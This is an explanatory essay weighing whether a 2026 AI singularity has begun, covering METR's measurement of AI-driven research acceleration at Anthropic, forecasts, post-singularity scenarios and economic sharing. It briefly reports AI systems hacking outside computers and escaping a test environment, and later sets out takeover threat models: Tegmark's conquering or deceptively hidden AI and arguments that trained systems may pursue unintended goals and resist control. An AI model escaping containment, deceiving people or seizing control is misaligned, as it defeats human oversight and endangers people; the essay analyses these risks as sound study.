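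Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with OpenAI, made a similar claim on the social network X. As evidence, he cited AI systems that had hacked outside computers and solved open mathematical problems, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a longer argument on 17 October, in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. "The singularity is here," he told an audience of economists, bankers and officials. The text, published two days later in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), defines the singularity as a period when AI drastically speeds up science and technology, until people struggle to keep up. He said that AI systems now write software better than most engineers and have proposed solutions to famous mathematical problems, designed viruses from scratch and operated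 laboratory equipment remotely.

Clark quoted Vinge's line about discarding our models, but his own definition is much closer to what Yudkowsky called accelerating change. His examples are things AI has only recently learned to do, which is different from science as a whole speeding up. Clark put that mostly in the future, telling his audience to expect it "in the coming years".

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, called the idea that AI has passed this point "laughable". He takes the singularity to be a step beyond AGI, as Good did, and thinks AI has not even reached AGI. With the researcher Miles Brundage, he drew up ten tasks that an AGI should do as well as the best human experts. They include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, drafting legal briefs without inventing cases, and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. This is a reasonable test of AGI,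 but it has little to do with acceleration, because an AI that couldn't write a good screenplay could still make AI research much faster.

Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, rejected the hacking incidents as evidence. He blamed the Hugging Face attack on incompetence, because engineers routinely build test environments that prevent such escapes. Even if he is too harsh on the engineers, a break-in shows something about a model's skill and a company's security, but very little about how fast AI is improving. Crowcroft accepted that AI is slowly starting to do most of the work of improving AI. He compared this to compilers and debuggers, which programmers have long used to make better programming tools.

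The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected to relying on a feeling that the decisive moment has come. He said that from any point on an exponential curve, the future looks impossibly steep and the past looks flat. Trusting that impression is the same mistake as seeing a "knee" in the curve. Seth's objection is a good answer to Altman, but it doesn't affect the stronger evidence, which is a comparison of measured growth rates in two periods.

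### Who gains from the claim?

Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Clark all work for companies that sell AI. On 26 October, nine days after Clark's lecture, Anthropic filed a prospectus for its first sale of shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that investors were expected to value the company at more than $1 trillion. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* describes recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan. Fortune (2026) had pointed out in June that Anthropic was publishing figures on how much of its code Claude wrote just as the company prepared to go public.

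Crowcroft's explanation is that the companies are "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". That may be part of the reason, but a company also invites regulation when it announces that it may lose control of its product. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the prospectus's warning that AI progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". The warning could reflect real alarm or salesmanship, but it could also reflect a lawyer's caution, because companies have a legal reason to list every risk that investors might later sue over.

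Financial interests affect the other side too. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, opposed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for AI companies to slow down together, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Nvidia sells chips to those companies, which would buy them more slowly during a slowdown.

Clark admitted that he both describes what is happening in AI and helps cause it. His interests are a reason to want evidence from someone else, and some has appeared since November.

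### Is the growth rate itself rising?

Anthropic invited METR, which developed the time-horizon measure, to examine whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Over 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

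The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two. Taking other evidence into account as well, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3.

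The result depends a good deal on the method. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support a different explanation, in which one model, Claude Mythos, was a sudden improvement and the pace otherwise stayed the same. Only the unreleased models make that explanation hard to believe, and outsiders can't test them.

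Public data for the whole industry are much less dramatic. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's figure of 14 for the average since September 2024. The index's growth rate had increased earlier, by about 90% after April 2024. As late as January 2025, AI wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code, so progress can almost double in speed with little help from AI.

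Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up. The horizon originally doubled about every seven months, and *METR Time Horizons* puts the later doubling time at about three and a half months, though it says this could be an artefact. METR's own estimate for the period since 2023 is somewhat slower, at 131 days. The measure can't show what has happened since, because the best models had reached 16 hours by May, when METR said its current tasks gave unreliable results above that length.

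A growth rate that has risen once is different from one that keeps rising. Suppose a company's models gained 10 points a year until October 2025 and 19 points in the year after that. They would gain another 19 points the following year if the pace jumped only once, but about 36 if it rose by the same factor every year. The two cases are identical until October 2026, so METR's comparison of two averages can't distinguish them.

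There are weak signs that the speed-up is still rising. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's documents for two models released earlier in the autumn gave figures of at least 1.5 and about 1.7. The figure reached 1.9 once METR added the latest internal models. But the differences between these figures are well within the margin of error.

Revenue is a misleading measure of the same trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But he cautions that OpenAI has been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total can accelerate even when neither company does. If one company earns $90 and grows 3.5-fold each year, and another earns $10 and grows tenfold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year,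 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to only about 4.4-fold a year.

So Anthropic's growth rate has risen, probably by a factor of 1.3 to 3. This meets the weak form of the test, for one company. The strong form, in which the rate keeps rising, is still open. If an outside evaluator found in late 2027 that the rate had risen by a similar factor again, and other companies showed the same pattern, the strong form would be hard to deny. A return to the old rate would suggest that Anthropic had just had an unusually good year.

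### Is the improvement loop self-sustaining?

An intelligence explosion would require the loop of improvements to continue without a growing supply of people or chips. Most of the evidence on this comes from Anthropic's own figures. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports the figures in the amended prospectus, and Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026) reports the share of research work that AI does with only light supervision.

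| Measure | Result | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Code contributions written by Claude, September 2026 | over 90% | Anthropic |
| Code per engineer, July to September 2026, compared with 2024 | over 45 times | Anthropic |
| Research and development work AI did under light supervision, August 2026 | 26%, up from 1% in March | Anthropic |
| Productivity with the best internal model, compared with no AI | about 12 times | Anthropic's staff, about themselves |
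| Speed of benchmark progress, compared with before October 2025 | 1.9 times | METR, from Anthropic's scores |

The 26% figure is Anthropic's report on its own work, and the company used its own models to rate how much of that work AI was leading.

The code figures are the least informative. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, which Anthropic said almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. One quarter later, the prospectus gave a figure of more than 45 times. The two figures may not be fully comparable, since the first describes the typical engineer and the second is an average, but no other measure of the company's activity seems to have grown fivefold in those three months.

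The twelvefold figure comes from interviews and informal polls on the company's chat system. METR (2026) explained in a May survey report that people tend to overestimate their own speed because they take on extra tasks when AI can do them quickly, including tasks that would not otherwise have been worth doing. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and for counting a missing answer as a negative one.

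Even so, the gap between 12 and 1.9 is probably not all exaggeration. The steps that AI can't do limit the speed of the whole process, so the next doubling may have to come from work that people still do. By Anthropic's account, that includes some of the most important work. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, wrote in a reply that METR had concluded AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own" (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but found it hard to say exactly how much.

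METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, if the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 without it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but that METR did not think these could explain why it lasted.

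That is good evidence that a feedback loop exists, but much weaker evidence that the loop could sustain itself. Anthropic's computing power did not need to grow faster than before for the pace to double, but it was still growing, and the company has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to more of it. Nobody has observed the pace when the supply of chips stays fixed, which is the case that models of a software explosion describe.

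METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data. Anthropic also removed the detailed analysis of them from the public version, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the cuts by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would help competitors go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about bottlenecks, the most important point here. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

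### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains something close to an official test of whether a singularity has begun. A model would meet it if it could replace all the company's research staff at a competitive cost. AI could also meet it by helping to double the pace of progress, but only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

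In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the private version of that report, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. These estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the factor-of-two threshold, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that they had not.

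The company then changed its public position within about two weeks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus. In the first, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold".

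This determination is the strongest statement of its kind in the documents, but Anthropic based it on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. Its policy sensibly allows this, because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, and a company that waited for proof would take its precautions too late. But this approach makes the determination less useful as evidence, particularly because Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind it. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called that assessment uncertain. The model did not seem close to replacing the research staff.

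OpenAI's claim is more modest. In September it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which handles well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI aims to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

In a paper published on 28 September, more than 20 researchers treat the intelligence explosion as still to come. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. As Stan reports, they argue that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could carry out research projects lasting months. If AI reached expert level, one developer could run the equivalent of millions of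 top researchers. They write that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close."

Clark signed that sentence less than three weeks before he told the IMF that the singularity had begun. The two statements are compatible only if a singularity can begin before an intelligence explosion does. His forecasts also suggest that the explosion is still to come. In May he gave odds of at least 60% that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which leaves up to a 40% chance that none will.

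On present evidence, the loop is running but still depends on people and a growing supply of chips, so this test is not met. The clearest sign of a change would be AI designing and training a model without human direction, followed by a successor that was at least as large an improvement and took no longer to arrive. A less demanding sign would be progress that kept speeding up at a company whose research staff and computing power had stopped growing.

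### Do forecasts now fail?

Vinge's singularity is the point where our models of the future stop working. Several forecasts did go wrong in 2026. METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. Extrapolating from the old seven-month doubling of METR's time horizon would have predicted about 11-fold growth over two years, whereas a doubling every 131 days gives about 48-fold.

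Sceptics' evidence also went out of date quickly. Live Science cited ARC-AGI, a test of learning new skills on which people score close to 100% and the best AI model scored 30.2% on 24 July. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions of the foundation that runs the test.

These errors are large, but all of them came from underestimating the speed of a known trend, and forecasters could correct them by changing a number. Some people had also predicted the acceleration. Mowshowitz judges METR's result to be several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research. A forecast of something so unusual is successful if it is wrong by only a few months.

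Anthropic's admission that it noticed an acceleration only afterwards is more worrying, because it concerns the present. A company that can't tell how fast it is moving will struggle to predict where it will be in a year. Seth thinks people can identify a singularity only in hindsight, and Anthropic's experience lends his view some support. Yet the company's determination of 10 November is partly a forecast about future models, so anyone who thought prediction had broken down couldn't rely on it.

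The dates people now give are fairly close together. Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. OpenAI's target, the extrapolations in the Hinton and Bengio paper and Clark's forecast all fall in 2028. These dates could all be wrong, but anyone will be able to check them within about two years.

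This test is therefore not met either. It would be met if forecasts made only a few months ahead began to miss regularly and by wide margins, in medicine, energy and the economy as well as on AI benchmarks, and if correcting the trend line no longer helped. Vinge expected forecasting to fail in this way only after machines had overtaken people, so the forecasts for 2027 and 2028 cover the period leading up to his singularity and would reveal little about what comes after it.

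## What outcomes have been predicted, and which would be good?

Predictions about life after a singularity range from the end of most disease to human extinction. The hopeful ones describe plausible ways for machines to produce enormous wealth and knowledge, but are much vaguer about how everyone would get a share. People also disagree about which outcomes would be good, even when they agree about what would happen.

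### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, described twelve possible outcomes in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each in a sentence or two. The table sorts them by whether people survive, who is in control and whether people are well off. A cyborg here is a person merged with machines, and an upload is a human mind copied into software.

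| Scenario | What happens | Do people survive? | Who is in control? | Are people well off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | People, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences coexist under property rights | Yes | Property owners | If they own enough |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI enforces strict rules that most people welcome | Yes | AI | Yes |
| Egalitarian utopia | Society abolishes property and guarantees everyone an income | Yes | People, cyborgs and uploads | Yes |
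| Gatekeeper | An AI blocks any other superintelligence and otherwise interferes little | Yes | People, within that limit | Fairly, but progress stops |
| Protector god | A hidden AI makes people happy while they feel in control | Yes | AI | Yes |
| Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligence and use its inventions | Yes | Whoever holds the AI | Depends on the holder |
| Conquerors | An AI gets rid of humanity | No | AI | No |
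| Descendants | AIs replace people, who see them as worthy heirs | No | AI | Until they die out |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some people, who feel like zoo animals | Some | AI | No |
| 1984 | A surveillance state bans certain AI research | Yes | A human government | Probably not |
| Reversion | Society goes back to living like the Amish | Yes | People | Not by modern standards |
| Self-destruction | People wipe themselves out before building a superintelligence | No | Nobody | No |

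At least some people survive in nine of the twelve scenarios, but few readers would find all nine acceptable. People can have only one of well-being and control, as they do under the benevolent dictator (well-being) and in the reversion (control). Only the egalitarian utopia has a favourable answer in every column. Tegmark doubts that it would last, because someone would eventually build a superintelligence, which is what the gatekeeper is meant to prevent.

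In the "enslaved god" scenario, a superintelligence does what people tell it, which is probably closest to what most AI companies are aiming for. The result depends on who gives the orders, since the same machine could cure diseases for everyone or keep one government in power indefinitely. The machine could also escape human control, so this scenario might turn into one of the others.

Tegmark doesn't attach probabilities to his list. He told IEEE Spectrum that he really doesn't like it when people ask what will happen, and he invited people to vote online for the outcome they prefer.

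### Merging with machines

Kurzweil expects people to become superhumanly intelligent, which was one of the routes Vinge described. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he predicts that in the 2030s tiny robots will enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect its outer layers to computers in the cloud. He thinks this will have expanded human intelligence a millionfold by 2045. He also expects that each year of medical research will eventually add more than a year to people's remaining lives.

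The technology is still at an early stage. The first person to receive a brain implant from Musk's company Neuralink, in 2024, got 1,024 electrodes, while a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If the number of electrodes doubled every year, there would be one for each neuron by about 2050, although a useful connection might need far fewer.

It is also unclear how human the result would be. Suppose the artificial part of someone's mind starts out equal to the biological part and doubles in power every year. After ten years it does more than 99.9% of the thinking, and after twenty the biological part does about a millionth. Kurzweil replies that a person is a pattern, which can survive a gradual change of material, as it already does when the body replaces its molecules. This reasonably answers the worry that the person would die, but a mind that had grown a millionfold might no longer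 want what the original person wanted.

### Decades of medicine in a few years

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives a more detailed forecast that doesn't require anyone to merge with a machine. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and runs as millions of copies. He rejects the idea that it would transform the world in days, because experiments take time and some data don't exist yet. He expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks such limits would soon matter more than extra intelligence.

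Amodei, a former biologist, estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as CRISPR. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. As evidence, he notes that the same few researchers tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. He also argues that many could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

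A tenfold speed-up would bring the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. Amodei is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments can't begin until others have finished. Among the results he considers possible are:

- prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases
- a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths
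- cures for most mental illness
- a human lifespan of about 150 years.

Some of these predictions go beyond the trends Amodei cites. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% cut would take almost 150 years, so AI would have to do more than compress a century of ordinary progress. He calls a lifespan of 150 "on trend" because life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. But most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, and Amodei accepts that slowing ageing would take different treatments. He also cites drugs that make rats live 25–50% longer, which is more relevant evidence, though many treatments that work in rodents fail in people.

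Clinical trials are an obvious obstacle. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit. American regulators authorised the Covid-19 vaccines, which worked very well, after about nine months. His argument is good for drugs that cure an infection within weeks but weaker for a drug against ageing. Amodei concedes that even if researchers doubled the human lifespan within his ten years, they might not know it by then.

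### Cheap intelligence

In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman (2025) argues that ideas and energy have been the main limits on human progress, and that both will become abundant in the 2030s. People would have to build the first million humanoid robots in the usual way. Those robots could then mine materials, drive trucks and run the factories that make more robots, chips and data centres. Once machines build the data centres, the cost of intelligence should fall to near the cost of the electricity it uses.

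Altman thinks the singularity will be gentle because people get used to change. He writes that "wonders become routine", and that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. He admits that whole classes of jobs will disappear but expects people to find new things to do, as they did after the Industrial Revolution.

That precedent is less reassuring than Altman suggests. The economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Workers did eventually benefit, but many had died by then. Altman also says that AI might do a decade's worth of research in a month. At that pace, as much would change in four months as now changes in a 40-year career, and nobody has shown that people can adapt so quickly.

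Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accuses Altman of trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine, when by default it will not be. Altman does say that developers must first make sure that AI does what people collectively want over the long term, and then keep superintelligence cheap, widely available and out of the control of any one person, company or country. Meeting these two conditions is most of the problem, and Altman's essay has little on how to do it.

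Clark declared in his IMF lecture that the singularity had begun, but he spoke mainly about sharing its benefits. He expects most of those benefits to come from science, where AI could supply the growing number of researchers that new discoveries require. Clark said that there was only one of him and that he had taken almost 40 years to gain the experience to give the speech. An AI system needs that preparation only once, and can then run as thousands of copies. Each human scientist could supervise hundreds or thousands of artificial experts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*.

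The figure in that headline comes from an extreme scenario that Anthropic's economists modelled, not a forecast. In it, American output rises 43% in four years, from $30.8 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030, or a little over 9% a year. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, gave a much lower estimate in a speech before the meetings at which Clark spoke. Infobae's *Anthropic aboga por compartir mecanismos de seguridad a falta de regulación común* (2026) reports her saying that AI could add up to half a percentage point a year to world growth if countries manage it well. Over four years, that would make the world economy about 2% larger than it would otherwise have been.

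### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, both of the research organisation Forethought, imagine the discoveries and events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast to explore what such a speed-up would be like. The first moon landing is in mid-1929. The first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

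People would not speed up with their technology. Elections, court cases and schooling would take as long as before, but ten times as many inventions would arrive between elections. MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare this to technology advancing at its historical pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Their estimate uses the same kind of equation as Jones's, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for technology as a whole. Since λ is far below β, technology in general would not produce runaway growth by itself. The estimate doesn't require it to, because the extra researchers would come from AI, whose supply grows much faster than the human population.

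On their figures, technology has raised average incomes by about 1% a year, or 2.7-fold in a century. To make the same gain in a decade at a steady pace, research effort would have to rise about 500-fold by the end, because ideas keep getting harder to find. If laboratories and equipment account for 30% of research and their quantity doesn't change, the amount of thinking would have to rise about 7,600-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse use rounder, more cautious figures of 1,000 and 10,000. They project that AI's research capability will grow at least ten-billion-fold in the decade after it matches people, far more than either figure.

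But that margin depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a lack of experiments. Their equation sets the elasticity of substitution between the two at 1. If it were 0.5, even unlimited thinking would make progress only about 2.5 times as fast, unless the number of laboratories grew too. A century of progress in a decade is therefore much more plausible in mathematics and software than in particle physics.

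MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an "industrial explosion" once AI and dexterous robots can replace nearly all human labour, with industrial output doubling every few years or even every few months. In their example, a $100,000 robot takes over a job paying $50,000 a year. It works almost around the clock, so it does the work of five people, worth $250,000 a year. It costs perhaps $25,000 a year to run, so it pays for itself in less than six months, and the owner can then buy another.

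### Why abundance would not share itself

In the robot example, the $50,000 that used to go to a worker now goes to the robot's owner. Most people get their share of economic growth through wages, and if machines did nearly all the work, that share would shrink towards nothing unless governments or owners provided income in some other way. Competition between robot owners would help anyone who still had an income by making goods cheaper, but land would stay scarce.

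MacAskill and Moorhouse write that shared abundance "isn't guaranteed". Most of the new wealth could go to a few people, or established interests could persuade governments to hold back growth. In the Anthropic scenario, an extra $13 trillion divided equally would give every American about $38,000 a year. If it went to shareholders instead, the richest tenth of households would get most of it, because they own about nine-tenths of the shares that American households hold.

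Altman proposes giving everyone access to superintelligence. This would help as long as a person with an AI could produce something the AI couldn't produce alone. Amodei thinks this could remain true for a while, because a person who does the last 10% of a job becomes very productive when AI does the other 90%. In the long run, he expects AI to become so good and so cheap that the present economy stops making sense. He suggests that a universal basic income might be a small part of the solution, but admits nobody has a good picture of the rest.

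Sharing between countries may be harder still. Income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Amodei's "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in developing countries. If income per person grew at that rate, sub-Saharan Africa would reach about $12,400 in ten years, close to China's present level, and today's American level in twenty. He is more hopeful about medicine and guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

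Great abundance could also make sharing easier. Suppose two rival countries could either fight over a world economy of 100 units or cooperate and let it grow to 1,000. A country with a fifth of the larger economy would have 200 units, twice what it would get by winning all of the smaller one. MacAskill and Moorhouse think governments might cooperate more if they knew how much there was to gain. This assumes that governments want wealth for its own sake, but they often care more about being stronger than their rivals.

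### What would people live for?

Even a perfectly fair distribution would leave open the question Bostrom (2024) asks in *Deep Utopia*. He imagines a world where superintelligence has solved every practical problem, so that nobody needs human effort for anything, and calls this condition "post-instrumental". Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that most earlier utopias were "shallow", meaning that they still had scarcity and illness but handled them better.

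Technology could make more than paid work unnecessary. Someone who no longer needed a job might take up running or learn Spanish, but a pill could make her just as fit and a brain implant could teach her the language instantly. According to *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024), by the philosopher Matthew Hammerton, AI could outdo us at almost anything we might consider doing, including our own personal enrichment. Bostrom doesn't think this is close, and Kirkus Reviews' *Deep Utopia* quotes his remark that "we appear in no imminent danger of running out of woe."

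His answer lists five kinds of value that could survive:

- **Pleasure.** Technology could make people feel wonderful nearly all the time.
- **Rich experience.** People could enjoy beauty, understanding and love, and not just a pleasant sensation.
- **Activity for its own sake.** They could still do things because they liked doing them.
- **Artificial purpose.** They could set themselves goals that require their own effort, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole.
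- **Ties to other people and to tradition.** Some tasks need a particular person. A machine can't keep someone's promise for him, or take his place at his daughter's wedding.

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick raised a well-known objection to relying on pleasure. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked while they floated in a tank. He argued that most of us would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do things, not just feel as if we had done them. Bostrom's list allows for this by including activity and other people.

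Artificial purpose may seem pointless, because nothing bad happens if a golfer misses. Amodei thinks this matters less than people fear. Few of us are the best in the world at anything, and it doesn't seem to bother us much. Chess has grown more popular since computers became unbeatable at it. But chess players also have other people who need them, and a life made up entirely of games might feel different.

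There is little evidence on how satisfied people would be if machines did every useful task better than they could, since nobody has lived in such a world. Erik Lindqvist and colleagues (2020) found that winners of large Swedish lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, so freedom from financial need does not by itself seem to make people miserable. But most winners kept working. People who lose their jobs tend to become much less satisfied, and the lost income explains only part of that. Some of the rest may be due to shame, which might disappear if nobody had a job.

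Bostrom adds that technology would let people change human nature, so they could remove their own boredom. They would then no longer feel the problem, but this would satisfy a critic only if a purposeless life is bad because of how it feels.

### Is it still utopia if a machine is in charge?

People who agreed on every fact about Tegmark's benevolent dictator could still disagree about whether it was good. In his book, the AI divides the Earth into sectors for different tastes, such as art, religion and traditional living, and lets people move between them. Nobody is poor or ill. Someone who judges a society by how well its members live would find little to complain about, but someone who thinks adults should govern themselves would find it intolerable, because no vote could change the rules. Even if 95% of people were content, about 400 million would not be, and they would have nowhere to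 live outside the AI's rule.

The protector god does not rule openly, but it raises a problem of honesty, because to stay hidden it has to let people feel that they run their own lives even where they don't. It probably also has to let some avoidable tragedies happen, since a world without accidents would reveal its existence.

How people judge the gatekeeper scenario depends partly on what they fear most. A gatekeeper would protect against a hostile superintelligence but permanently stop technological progress, including much of the medicine that Amodei hopes for. Cancer alone kills about ten million people a year. The "descendants" scenario divides people even more sharply. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec welcomed intelligent machines as humanity's heirs, but most people see this outcome as extinction, even if the machines replaced humans gently.

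Since people disagree so much, it may be wiser to judge an outcome by whether they could later reverse it. Tegmark's benevolent dictator would be far less objectionable if people could dismiss it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, for example, that countries could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system for now, to allow time to decide who should own what lies beyond it. Waiting also disadvantages people who would have benefited from an earlier decision.

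### Is the singularity a religious idea?

Critics sometimes call the singularity "the rapture of the nerds", after the Christian belief that God will take the faithful up to heaven. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, described the similarities in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He argued that writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil expect a flawed world to give way soon to a perfect one, in which people live on in new and better bodies.

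Some people inside the industry see the danger too. Amodei dislikes it when AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and thinks it is dangerous to view practical goals in essentially religious terms. Clark writes in *Import AI 410* that many people go into AI policy for "eschatological" reasons, meaning that they literally worry about the end of the world.

The singularity's resemblance to religious prophecy helps explain why the idea appeals to people, but it doesn't show that the idea is false. A sober description of nuclear war also sounds like the Book of Revelation. Unlike religious prophecy, claims about AI depend on measurements that critics can check, such as the growth rates of computing power and research output. Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029 can be tested within a few years.

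The comparison is more useful as a warning against wishful thinking. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds tended to predict that this would become possible just before they would otherwise die. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) looked for the same pattern in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found no sign of it. But more than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made, and experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. This suggests the forecasters had little evidence to work from.

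## How could it end badly, and how likely do experts think that is?

Researchers fear that a machine could cause a disaster by resisting human control, or that ordinary political and business pressures could lead to one even if machines obey. In the latest large survey, about half of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of human power. These estimates depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded. Some computer scientists think the fears are based on a mistaken view of how technology spreads.

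### Why a very capable machine might have bad goals

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sets out the usual two-part argument for expecting a takeover. The first part is the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding the means to an end. A chess program that gets better at winning doesn't become kinder to its opponents, and if a programmer reversed its goal, the same skill would help it lose as fast as possible.

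A machine could know what people consider right without being moved by it, as some people do. Some philosophers argue that a sufficiently rational mind would discover what is morally right and act on it, but a machine could be very good at planning and engineering without being rational in the broader sense they mean.

The orthogonality thesis establishes only that a superintelligence with terrible goals is possible. The worry that someone might build one by accident comes from how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers in a modern system until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing a goal into it, and many different goals could produce the same scores. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the goals developers specify in training will not remain the ones that matter, and that engineers can't inspect the plans of a network they have "grown", according to International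 Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. A common analogy is human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who had many descendants but gave them a desire for sex and affection, and they later invented contraception.

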